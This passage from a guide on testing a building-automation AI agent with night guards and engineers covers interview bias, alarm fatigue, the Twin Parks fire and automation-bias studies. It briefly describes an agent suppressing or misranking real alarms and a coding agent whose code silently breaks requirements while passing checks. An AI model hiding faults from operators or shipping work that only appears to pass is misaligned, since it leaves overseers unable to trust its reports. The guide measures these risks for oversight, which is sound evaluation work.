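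Disguising the systems in the fifth step can also be hard, because guards will recognise the alarm list they have used for years. The evaluator can redesign both screens in the same style or compare two agents instead. Dell and colleagues found that 38 of 50 drivers chose the better video when the interviewer claimed neither, which suggests that the effort is worthwhile. But they warn that researchers can rarely remove every association.

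Dell and colleagues suggest reducing the social distance between interviewer and participant, so a guard may be franker with an interviewer who has worked night shifts than with a visiting executive. If a translator is needed, the evaluator should have the questions translated and checked in advance.

### Rewriting leading questions

A leading question often assumes that the agent helped and asks only how much. The neutral versions below allow for either answer or ask what happened.

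| Leading question | Problem | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| "How much time did the agent save you tonight?" | Assumes that it saved time | "Did the work take more time, less time or about the same with the agent? What took the time?" |
| "Was the override easy to find?" | Suggests the answer, and makes "no" sound like a confession | "What did you do when you wanted to change the agent's setting?" |
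| "Would you feel safer with the agent watching the clinic?" | Mentions only the benefit | "For which tasks, if any, would you want the agent on, and for which would you want it off?" |

When a question has fixed options, half the participants should hear them in reverse order. The interviewer also has to react neutrally. If the interviewer smiles at praise but responds to criticism with "Are you sure?", participants will soon learn which answer to give.

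### Why behaviour counts for more

A guard who wants to please the evaluator can easily tell how to answer a satisfaction question, but wanting to please doesn't help the guard spot a wrong approval request among correct ones. So if guards rate the override 4.5 out of 5 but six of 15 can't find it, the evaluator should report that it is hard to find.

The same pressures can affect behaviour. A guard who thinks the evaluator wants the agent to succeed may approve more of its requests. Dell and colleagues cite field trials by Brown, Reeves and Sherwood in which people changed how they used a system partly to give the researchers good data. The interviewer can also affect performance. *Procedural Bias*, a chapter in an open textbook, reports Davis and Silver's 2003 finding that African American respondents answered fewer questions about politics correctly when the interviewer was European American.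 The neutral script and the choice of interviewer therefore matter even when the evaluator only scores actions.

Interviews are still useful because a log can't show why someone acted or what happened away from the screen. A guard might have phoned the clinic on a personal mobile before refusing a request, or the engineer might keep a handwritten list of rooms where the agent always gets the setpoint wrong. The evaluator probably wouldn't think to ask about that list in a questionnaire.

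Questions work best when they ask about events soon after they happen, with the recording available, such as "What did you look at before you pressed yes?" Dell and colleagues recommend seeking facts over opinions. They cite research in Indonesian health centres, where patients tended to withhold criticism from the government workers who interviewed them. The researchers there suggested asking about events and behaviour instead. Criticism also deserves more weight than praise when a participant has reason to fear giving it, though an engineer worried about job cuts may have reason to exaggerate it.

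### Planted errors and deception

The evaluator can plant errors without deceiving participants by asking for general consent beforehand, as for the sessions under stress: "Some of the alarms and proposals in these sessions may be wrong. We won't say which ones until afterwards." Valid consent depends on people knowing what they are agreeing to, and this wording tells them to expect possible errors. Because it doesn't identify the errors, a guard can still take a false request for a real one, as the test requires.

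This differs from telling guards that an expert has checked every proposal, which would be a lie and would also encourage them to approve. Dell and colleagues told participants something false about the phones to measure bias, but a test of a building agent rarely needs such deception. The evaluator can truthfully describe the study in broad terms, as research into how night staff deal with alarms and requests.

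A drawback of the warning is that guards who expect errors will look harder for them. Asking for consent a few weeks ahead and including sessions with no planted errors should reduce this effect, but probably won't remove it. If many guards still approve a wrong request after the warning, the result is even more worrying. Planted errors should be tested on a simulator, since a false alarm in the live building could draw the guard away from a real alarm.

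The evaluator should debrief participants on the same day, explain which errors were planted and why, ask whether anything was upsetting, and let them withdraw their data. Participants can agree not to tell colleagues the details until everyone has finished. The evaluator should also tell them how often the real agent makes mistakes, if that has been measured. Otherwise, a guard who has just seen four bad proposals in an hour may ignore good ones at the start of the next real shift.

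## How is alarm fatigue measured?

Repeated false alarms, like bad proposals, can make people ignore real ones. This alarm fatigue can show up as slower, rarer or less careful responses, so an evaluator needs to know how many alarms people get and how their responses change over time. Most published benchmarks measure only the number of alarms, which a computer can count.

### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

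Suppose the building automation system in the invented tower makes 1,000 checks a day on fans, pumps and doors, and two of them concern real faults. The system detects 95% of real faults and raises a false alarm on 3% of the checks where nothing is wrong. An average day then looks like this:

- real alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- false alarms: 998 × 0.03 = 29.9
- share of alarms that are real: 1.9 ÷ 31.8 = 6%

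Staff get about 32 alarms a day and 30 of them are false, even though the system is right on 97% of its checks. Most alarms are false because healthy checks outnumber faulty ones by 499 to 1. The false share is about 94%, which is within the 90% to 95% of security alarms that Honeywell's technology chief called false at Voyager.

If an engineer cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.3%, about 5 alarms a day remain, and 39% of them are real. Better detection would barely help, because at the original false-alarm rate only 6.3% of alarms would be real even if the system caught every fault. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) likewise notes that even very sensitive detectors often give warnings that are mostly false.

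The usual way to reduce false alarms is to widen the range of permitted values, but then the system also misses more faults. If detection fell to 80% while the false-alarm rate fell to 0.3%, 35% of alarms would be real, but the system would miss about four faults every ten days, up from one.

### How people adjust to false alarms

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding coordination task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. The alarms also varied in urgency, with green, yellow and red lights and sounds from aircraft cockpits. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so they answered roughly half the alarms when half were true. The other 10% or so answered either all the alarms or none.

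When 75% of alarms are true, matching leads to more mistakes than answering every alarm. Someone who answers a random 75% of them handles 62.5% correctly (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while someone who answers them all is right 75% of the time. In a building, a wasted walk to the plant room also matters far less than patients going without fresh air, so staff should answer every alarm from critical equipment, even if few are real.

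If the tower's staff matched their responses in this way, they would answer about two alarms a day at either false-alarm rate (6% of 32 or 39% of 5). But they would catch about 41 real faults a year at the higher rate and about 269 at the lower one.

These figures are rough. A 6% share of true alarms is far below anything Bliss and colleagues tested, and an experienced engineer doesn't choose at random which alarms to answer. In the laboratory, people also ignore far fewer alarms when they can check whether each one is real, although this depends on how busy they are. A live airflow reading beside the fan alarm might therefore help the guard more than a louder sound.

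False alarms can also slow people down. Getty and colleagues found that people tended to react more slowly to warnings that were less often right. A test that records only whether the guard eventually answered would miss this effect.

### What to record

The first five measures in the table below describe the alarms, and the last three describe how people respond to them. The targets come from Emerson, a maker of industrial control systems, which calls them typical of process plants such as refineries.

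| Measure | How to count it | Typical process-plant target |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per operator per hour | New alarms divided by the hours when somebody is there to answer | Under 12; above 18 calls for action |
| Share needing action | Alarms that required somebody to do something, divided by all alarms | None listed |
| Time in alarm flood | Share of time when alarms arrive faster than the operator can handle them | Under 1%; above 5% calls for action |
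| Repeated alarms | Alarms that keep switching on and off; share that comes from the ten most frequent | No alarms that keep switching; top ten at most about 5% |
| Standing alarms | Alarms still active after 24 hours | Fewer than 5 on any day |
| Time to acknowledge | From the alarm to the tap that silences it | None listed |
| Time to act | From the alarm to the first useful step, such as calling the engineer | None listed |
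| Missed real alarms | Real alarms that nobody acted on in time, divided by all real alarms | None listed |

The share of alarms that need action should be close to 100%. Following industry standards, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) defines an alarm as indicating a problem that requires the operator to act. A message that requires no action belongs in a log. In IChemE's example, an alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

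Standing alarms are alarms that stay active after staff have acknowledged them. *The Psychology Behind Alarm Response*, by the consultancy Human Reliability, points out that they clutter the list and can hide important alarms. If the tower's list has shown the same twelve alarms since spring, the guard has little reason to look closely when a thirteenth appears.

The evaluator has to record the time to acknowledge an alarm separately from the time to act on it. Suppose the clinic's fan fails at 3:00, and the guard silences the alarm at 3:01 but doesn't phone the engineer until 3:40. A log that only records acknowledgements would show a one-minute response, when the guard took 40 minutes to act. Fatigue could even shorten the acknowledgement time, because someone who has stopped reading alarms can clear them quickly.

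Missed real alarms are the hardest to count, because the evaluator needs a list of real faults that doesn't depend on anyone having answered the alarm. Repair records, the engineer's inspections and tenant complaints can provide part of that list, and faults the evaluator plants provide the rest.

Software can also distort the count. Macquarie University's *Alarm Handling Subsystem (AHS) Requirements Specification* notes that many systems report each point's alarm separately instead of combining related alarms into one event. A failed chiller might therefore raise one alarm for itself and twenty for the rooms it no longer cools. The evaluator should count both alarms and events, since the guard has to read 21 messages about one fault.

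### Do the industrial benchmarks suit a building?

The process industries have three main references for alarm rates: EEMUA 191, from an association of companies that use industrial equipment (fourth edition, EEMUA, 2024); ISA-18.2, an American standard; and IEC 62682, the international standard (IEC, 2022). According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, all three give an average of 12 new alarms an hour as the most one operator can manage over the long term.

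The three aren't independent evidence for that number. Honeywell's *Alarm Management Standards* explains that the international standard was adapted from the American one and that all three use similar measures. Chemical Engineering reports that the targets rest largely on the practical experience of companies on the committees. The targets are therefore informed judgements about refineries and chemical plants, not measurements of the point at which people start missing alarms.

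The limit has also varied. Reising and Montgomery (2005) give EEMUA's recommendation for normal operation as less than one alarm per ten minutes, or half the 12-an-hour limit. Of the 37 refining and petrochemical operator consoles they measured, only about a third seem to have met this recommendation. Chemical Engineering warns that during an alarm flood, an operator may cope with ten alarms in ten minutes for a short time, but only if the alarms are simple.

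These limits are based on an operator who sits at a console and whose main job is to respond to alarms. The tower's day engineer might have one hour a day for alarms and need 20 minutes to walk to the equipment and check each one, which is enough time for three alarms a day. The 32 alarms in the worked example average only 1.3 an hour, well within the industrial benchmark, but checking them all would take more than ten hours. Even the 5 alarms that remain at the lower false-alarm rate would take over an hour and a half.

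A building therefore needs an alarm limit based on its own staff. The evaluator can time how long staff take to handle typical alarms, ask how much of the shift they have for this, and divide the available time by the time per alarm. The same method works for alarm floods. If a guard needs four minutes per alarm, three alarms in ten minutes are too many. The evaluator should separately count alarms that arrive while nobody is on duty, because a low average could hide a backlog of, say, forty alarms when the engineer arrives on Monday morning.

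The industrial measures of floods, repeated alarms and standing alarms remain useful because buildings can have these problems too. But a building could meet every target in the table and still have badly fatigued staff if most of its few alarms are false.

### What is known about alarm loads

Good measurements of ordinary building alarms are hard to find. CIM's *Preventing BMS Alarm Fatigue for Improved Efficiency* reports that facility managers receive an average of 12.5 alarms a day. CIM sells software that analyses building data, and the figure comes from managers' own reports. The figure also covers only the alarms managers receive, which may be far fewer than the system raises.

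The trade magazine ACHR News (2023) describes building operators so overwhelmed that they ignore alarms, miss critical ones or can't decide what to do. They tend to believe that most alarms are a nuisance, that the system has never worked properly and that they have no time to deal with it. The first belief may well be accurate, as the worked example shows. Checking each alarm is slow, which could explain why a number as small as 12.5 a day feels like too many.

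One apartment building has a better count of false alarms because the fire service responded to them. *False Alarm Reduction for Heritage House Condos* covers a six-storey building with 177 homes in Greensboro, North Carolina. The fire department responded to 375 false fire alarms in 2013, apparently all at this address. That is about one a day, and each gave residents a reason to take the next alarm less seriously.

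Hospitals have studied alarms more closely, though mainly those from bedside monitors. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew and colleagues logged every monitor alarm in one hospital's intensive care units for a month. They recorded millions, most of them silent, and the great majority of the heart-rhythm alarms that experts reviewed were false. Alarms in buildings are much rarer and can be harder to check, because a guard may be fifteen floors away from the equipment, while a nurse can look at the patient.

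ASHE, an American society for hospital engineers, has a *Building Automation Alarm Management Tool* that helps them define the risk, response and escalation for each type of building alarm. An evaluator can use the resulting plan as the answer key for a test, because it specifies who should do what and whom to call if nobody answers.

### Occupants and the Twin Parks fire

Occupants usually hear a siren without seeing an alarm list, and have to decide whether to leave, stay or ignore it. People often cite the fire at Twin Parks North West, a 19-storey apartment building in the Bronx, New York, as a case of alarm fatigue, and residents' accounts partly support this.

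Just before 11 a.m. on 9 January 2022, a space heater started a fire in an apartment on the second and third floors. Firefighters arrived about three minutes after the call, but smoke spread through the building and killed 17 people, eight of them children.

The alarm sounded straight away, but many residents said they had learned to ignore it, according to New York Times reports collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. Dana Nicole Campbell, who lived on the third floor, said it went off five or six times a day and made her roll her eyes. Anthony Romero, on the twelfth, woke to the alarm and thought nothing of it until he looked out and saw flames below. Former resident Sandra Clayton told a hearing that April that she had assumed the alarm was nothing, and that she got out because a neighbour shouted "Fire" down the hallway (House Committee on Financial Services, *A Matter of Life and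 Death*, 2022).

The owners disagreed, telling the Bronx Times that the fire alarms were working properly at the time (*Property owners of Twin Parks building maintain heat, hot water 'worked properly'*). Both accounts could be true, since an alarm that often sounds falsely can still sound for a real fire. Either could also be unreliable, because the owners were defending several lawsuits and the residents were remembering the alarm after a disaster. A log from the alarm panel would show how often the alarm sounded, but neither side's published account includes one.

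Fire officials instead attributed the deaths to open doors. *Testimony of New York City Fire Department Acting Commissioner Laura Kavanagh* (2022) states that the door of the burning apartment and some hallway and stairwell doors stayed open, which let toxic smoke reach every floor. It does not mention false alarms. Officials had determined within days of the fire that faulty self-closing doors created a chimney effect, and THE CITY (2022) later found that a state inspection had raised the same problem in 2019. The University of Maryland's slides, *Twin Parks Fire*, list at least three places where the smoke barriers failed. In May, News 12 (2026) reported that the Fire Department still uses Twin Parks as a lesson about closing doors.

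Daniel Nigro, the fire commissioner at the time, said that people would have been safest if they had stayed in their apartments. Some residents who ignored the alarm may therefore have been safer than those who ran for the stairs. Others, had they responded sooner, might have left before the smoke arrived or sealed their doors. Tenants argued that more people could have escaped if the owners had dealt with the false alarms. The Twin Parks fire is good evidence that residents had stopped trusting the alarm, but the official findings don't show that this caused any of the deaths.

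Residents of an apartment building in White Plains, New York, also told News 12 that after months of false alarms they no longer went outside when an alarm sounded. In WHYY's *False alarms lull residents into false sense of safety*, a man in a Philadelphia high-rise says he was used to ignoring alarms, but left when he saw smoke. Romero, Clayton and this man all acted on a second sign, which was flames, a shout or smoke. Reporters could hear only from people who got such a sign in time, but their accounts suggest that a message such as "Smoke on floor 3, stay in your flat and close the door" might work better than a siren alone.

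An evaluator who tests occupants should first find out what the building's fire plan tells them to do, then score whether they do it. The number of people who evacuate would be the wrong measure in a tower where most should stay put. The evaluator should not plant false fire alarms, since these would add to alarm fatigue. Announced drills and short interviews after each real activation are safer. The interviewer can ask what people heard, what they thought it meant and what they did next.

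### When the agent ranks or hides alarms

An agent can reduce the load by sending fewer alarms to people. *Reducing nuisance notifications from a building automation system*, a patent by Kumiawan, Fuller and colleagues, describes one simple method. The software compares each new alarm with a database of suppressed ones and, if it matches, sends nothing to the operator's phone. An agent based on a language model may make this judgement less predictably.

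Honeywell claims to cut unnecessary alerts by up to 90%. If an agent removed 90% of all the alarms in the worked example, about three a day would remain. The guard would feel the same relief in each of the following cases, but the effects on the building would differ greatly.

| What the agent removes | Real alarms left per day | Share of remaining alarms that are real | Missed or hidden faults per year |
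|---|---|---|---|
| Only false alarms | 1.9 | 60% | 37 |
| Mostly false alarms, but also one real alarm in five | 1.5 | 48% | 175 |
| Alarms at random | 0.2 | 6% | 661 |

The second agent hides 139 real alarms a year that the old system would have shown, but it could still be an improvement. If staff do match their response rate to the share of alarms that are true, they would act on about 265 real faults a year with this agent, compared with about 41 on the old list. Whether this is better overall depends on which alarms the agent hides. An owner might accept hidden alarms for office thermostats but not for the clinic's fans. Staff can also find an ignored alarm on the list an hour later, whereas a hidden one may go unnoticed until a patient complains.

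The test therefore has to measure both how many real alarms the agent suppresses and how much the agent relieves the operator. The system must log every alarm before the agent filters it. An engineer who doesn't know what the agent decided then checks a random sample of the suppressed alarms. If the engineer checks 300 and finds no real fault, up to 1% of the suppressed alarms could still be real, by the same formula used for the number of participants. At about 29 suppressed alarms a day, that could be more than 100 hidden faults a year. The evaluator should also check every suppressed alarm from critical equipment and plant known faults to see whether the agent passes them on.

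The test should also account for how the agent ranks alarms. A guard who needs two minutes per alarm can get through only five in ten minutes, so the test should count the clinic fan's alarm as suppressed if the agent ranks it sixth or lower. Staff who trust a shorter list may also stop looking for faults the agent hasn't reported.

The agent's own messages also add to the load on staff. Suppose it cuts alarms from 32 a day to 3 but sends 12 approval requests, 8 notices of changed setpoints and a daily summary. Staff then get 24 messages a day, a quarter fewer than before, although the vendor can truthfully advertise 90% fewer alarms. The requests may also take longer to judge than the alarms did, and staff can tire of them too. The evaluator should count everything that makes a phone buzz or needs an answer, including emails and calls from colleagues who got the same message.

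### Testing over several weeks

A one-hour laboratory test can measure how people adapt to a given share of true alarms, but not how months of false alarms affect a guard. At 32 alarms a day, a guard would see one or two in the hour, and probably no real ones. If the evaluator fits a week of alarms into the hour, the guard becomes busy, whereas the real problem is a long, quiet shift with an occasional false alarm. If the evaluator adds real faults to get enough data, the alarms become more reliable than in the building, and people respond better.

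A longer test could follow 20 night guards from several buildings for twelve weeks, with ten using the agent's ranked list and ten using the old list. About once a week, at a random time, each guard gets a seeded alarm. It looks like any other alarm but reports a fault the evaluator has invented, such as a stopped clinic fan, with airflow readings faked to match. Seeded alarms have to be rare, because frequent ones would raise the share of alarms that deserve a response and hide the fatigue the test is meant to measure.

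Seeded alarms normally belong on a simulator, but few owners can keep guards on one for twelve weeks. The evaluator can instead give the guards a copy of the live alarm list with seeded alarms added, while a colleague off site handles every genuine alarm. The guards' calls and commands go to this colleague, who carries out the ones the building needs. Every shift should run this way so that guards can't tell when a seeded alarm is due. The guards should agree to the arrangement in advance.

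The evaluator compares missed alarms and time to act in the first three weeks with those in the last three. Each group gets about 30 seeded alarms in each period. If the guards with the agent miss 3 in the first period and 12 in the last, the rise is unlikely to be chance, though it is somewhat less certain than it looks because the same guards appear repeatedly. A rise from 3 to 6 could easily be chance. If both groups get worse by a similar amount, the cause may be the alarms themselves or boredom with the test. If only the group with the agent gets worse, the agent's list is the more likely cause.

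This is expensive because someone has to be paid to cover every shift. A vendor that sells to hundreds of buildings could reasonably pay for it once per major version of the agent. An owner with a single tower can at least include alarm response times in the six-month follow-up and check repair records for faults that nobody acted on.

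## How can testers tell whether people rely on the agent too much or too little?

People who stop looking for faults that the agent hasn't reported are relying on it too much, and people who switch it off after one bad night may be relying on it too little. Testers can't distinguish the two by approval rates alone. An engineer who approves 90% of the agent's proposals is doing well if the 10% they reject are wrong, but badly if they reject 10% at random. Testers therefore have to know which proposals were right.

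### Four outcomes

An operator can accept or reject a proposal, and the proposal can be right or wrong:

| | The operator accepts | The operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposal | The offices cool down early and stay comfortable through a hot afternoon | The offices overheat, or the engineer has to do the work by hand |
| Wrong proposal | The clinic gets recirculated air during a vaccination session | The clinic keeps its fresh air |

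Accepting wrong proposals suggests over-reliance and rejecting right ones suggests under-reliance, but a single case proves neither, since careful people also make mistakes. The evaluator should judge whether a proposal was right by what the operator could have found out at the time. If the forecast was for a hot afternoon but a storm came instead, an engineer who approved early cooling still made a good decision.

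People make an error of commission when they follow a machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't report it. Omissions don't fit in the table because there is no proposal to accept or reject. If the clinic's fan stops and the agent raises no alarm, the guard can notice only by opening the clinic's screen unprompted and seeing that the airflow reads zero. To test for omissions, the evaluator therefore has to include some faults that the agent doesn't report, and count separately the ones people miss.

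### Two operators and forty proposals

Suppose two operators each judge the same 40 proposals, of which 32 are right and 8 are wrong.

| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Right proposals accepted | 30 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| Wrong proposals accepted | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Correct decisions | 32 of 40 (80%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |

The first operator has the better score but lets through six of the eight errors. Someone who approved everything without reading it would also score 80%, so by this measure the first operator's checking adds nothing. The second operator stops seven errors but also refuses 16 good proposals. The second operator does less harm if a wrong approval is more than 2.8 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The ratio is surely far higher for the clinic's air, but for office setpoints the two mistakes may be about equally bad.

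Signal detection theory, a method that grew out of work on radar, separates how well people tell right from wrong from how willing they are to say yes. It assumes that each proposal gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Right proposals look sounder on average, but the impressions overlap, and the operator accepts everything above some line. The distance between the two averages is called d′ ("d-prime"):

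d′ = z(share of right proposals accepted) − z(share of wrong proposals accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the first operator, d′ is 1.53 − 0.67 = 0.86. For the second, it is 0 − (−1.15) = 1.15. A d′ of zero would mean the operator accepts wrong proposals as often as right ones.

A second number, c, gives the position of the line. It is minus half the sum of the same two z values, so c is −1.10 for the first operator and +0.58 for the second. A negative c means the operator tends to accept.

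The operators clearly differ in their willingness to accept proposals. It is unclear whether they differ in ability, because each saw only eight wrong proposals, which gives each d′ a standard error of about 0.6. The formula also fails if an operator accepts all or none of either the correct or the wrong proposals, because z is then infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total.

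The distinction matters when the owner chooses a remedy. Telling the first operator to be stricter moves the line but does not change d′. To accept only one wrong proposal in eight, this operator would have to reject about 20 of the 32 right ones. Reducing both kinds of mistake at once requires a higher d′, which usually means giving the operator better information, such as the clinic's bookings beside the request.

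### The experiment behind the two kinds of error

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the standard experiment on automation bias in 1999. As Skitka describes in *Automation*, her report to NASA, 80 students flew eight simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

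The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six (41%), while those without it missed 0.18 (3%), so the events were not simply hard to see. On six other occasions, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six (65%). Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

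Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. An evaluator who reported only this total would recommend the aid without mentioning that it had introduced a new kind of error. For a building, the size of the gain matters less than where the new errors occur. A few more missed events might be acceptable for office thermostats but not for the clinic's fans.

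Skitka then tried some remedies on another 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no detectable difference, and neither did a second crew member. Telling students that they must check each instruction didn't reliably help. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions. An owner who plans to reduce over-reliance with a second guard or an on-screen reminder should test the remedy before counting on it.

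These participants were students using a joystick with nothing at stake, and the word "automation" may be too specific. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but some of it was labeled as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. People may partly be following advice whatever its source, and an evaluator can check this by presenting some of the same wrong proposals under the day engineer's name.

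Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" for a related reason. The term implies that the person is at fault, so organisations respond with training, which doesn't address every cause. A guard who missed the stopped fan may have trusted the agent's silence, or may have been on the phone to a tenant for the whole ten minutes.

### Professionals with a language model

Trained professionals make the same errors with current technology. In the summer of 2025, a randomised trial in Pakistan gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they could consult or ignore. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half received the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. *Automation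 Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the second group's reasoning scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. Their top diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the first group.

That average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation. Half of the second group's cases came with sound advice, and if those went equally well in both groups, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Only around 70% of the physicians consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. But the comparison group had good advice rather than none, so some of the gap may be help that the second group never got. Measuring the harm would have required a third group working without the model. A building test can make that comparison using its baseline run.

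Experience offers some protection against relying too much on wrong suggestions. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists got 79.7% of the ratings right when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying these figures directly to practice, partly because no real product was involved.

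Other studies report much lower rates, often because they include cases where the error could not have happened. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) puts automation bias at about 7% in a pathology experiment, because wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments. But the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. (In the same experiment, good advice corrected a wrong judgement only 29 times, so changing one's mind did more harm than good.) In the trial reported by *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful wrong prediction in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. The model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so the rate was 10% when the error was possible. Owners should ask vendors how often people accept the agent's advice when it is wrong.

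### When nothing looks wrong

Work that an agent has already done is harder to check than the written answers the physicians judged. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who knew the programming language Python. A coding agent wrote a short function for each of six tasks. Its code was correct in two tasks and visibly failed the automatic checks in two others. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

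Participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how they had done. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result, participants did some checking beyond what the study required, but often chose checks that couldn't expose the defect, such as running the supplied example again. In one defect, the code ignored refunds, which only a test that included a refund or a careful reading of the code would expose. In 35 tasks, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they looked at the evidence without understanding what it meant.

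The evaluator should record which information people looked at, as well as whether they looked. A guard might check the clinic's temperature screen before approving recirculated air, but the temperature doesn't show whether there are patients in the room. If many guards open the wrong screen, the remedy is probably to show them the right one.

Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Still, the result fits the suspicion that knowledge starts to matter once there is an error to catch, which the experiment with home energy advice couldn't test. On this evidence, an owner choosing night staff would do better to look for knowledge of ventilation than for familiarity with chatbots.

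### Do explanations help?

Vendors often answer worries about over-reliance by having the agent explain itself. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed, and it seems to depend mostly on whether the explanation makes the proposal easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites two discouraging medical studies. In one, visual explanations didn't remove the harm from biased AI recommendations. In the other, explanations that contained errors still made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses presented to them.

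Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of reliance separately in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them a language model's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

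The sources seem to have made physicians more willing to accept both good and bad answers. When the physician was wrong and the model right, physicians switched to the model's answer in 77% of cases if they thought a source supported it, and in 34% if they didn't. When the physician was right and the model wrong, they kept their own answer in 35% of cases if they thought a source supported the model's answer, and in 92% if they didn't. The last two figures are based on only 23 and 25 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign the support at random, so questions with convincing sources may have differed in other ways.

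Their method is useful for fault diagnosis, where an engineer can write down a likely cause before seeing the agent's. It fits approval requests less well, because the guard has no opinion about the clinic's air until the request arrives. Deciding first also changes what testers are measuring, because doing so itself reduces over-reliance, as *Trusting the Tool* notes.

A different sort of message did better in a trial with 72 physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that one group saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. This group's reasoning scored 7.6 points higher, though the true gain could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The light helps only to the extent that it is accurate, and models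 with the same weakness could all miss the same mistake and turn the light green.

If the agent writes "The clinic closes at six, so I propose recirculated air", the guard gets a plausible reason but nothing to check it against. "Last booking: 6:40 p.m." would show the guard that the closing time is wrong. To compare the two kinds of message, the evaluator shows each to half the guards, with the same planted errors, and reports how many right and how many wrong proposals each half accepted. If guards who see one kind accept more of both, that explanation has probably made the agent more persuasive without making the guards better at judging its proposals.

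### Distrust in buildings

The field evidence from buildings is mostly about people who reject automation. In *Building automation and perceived control* (2014), Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues followed Dutch office workers with automatic outdoor blinds for five months. In most of the 40 offices, somebody switched the automatic mode off permanently. The workers made 73.6% of the 3,433 recorded adjustments themselves, but this doesn't measure how often they rejected the automation, because every adjustment is manual once the automatic mode is off.

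In *Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption*, Meerbeek, van Druenen and colleagues (2014) simulated heating and cooling and found that the offices of people who switched off the blinds' automatic mode needed nearly three times as much energy as the offices of people who kept it on. The people who switched it off also rated their comfort slightly lower. They seem to have gained nothing, which looks like excessive distrust. But they may have had the rooms with the worst glare, and they might have been even less comfortable with the blinds on automatic. An office worker may also care more about the view than about the landlord's energy bill.

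How much people rely on automation also depends on how it behaves. In *Towards Occupant-Centered Automated Façade*, De la Barra Luegmayer (2026) found in experiments that people overrode disruptive automation more often and accepted systems they could understand, predict and easily control. Some of what owners call distrust is therefore a reaction to disruptions, such as blinds that move at the wrong moment.

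Operators also leave manual overrides in place for months. utiliVisor's *The Impact of Manual Overrides on Efficiency* describes a site where a power cut reset everything and cleared the forgotten overrides. Consumption then fell by 8% to 25%, depending on the building. utiliVisor sells energy services and had helped to optimise that plant, so the figures should be treated with caution. By itself, an old override is also weak evidence about trust. Buildings' *Are Your HVAC Controls Helping or Hurting?* gives the example of a manager who changes a temperature limit after a complaint and forgets to change it back. Evaluators therefore have to find out who set each override, and why, before counting it as a rejection of the agent.

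Laboratory experiments on "algorithm aversion" show how distrust can begin. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had people choose whether to base paid forecasts on a statistical model or on human judgement. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it beat the human. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject find such aversion and that it is strongest among highly trained experts.

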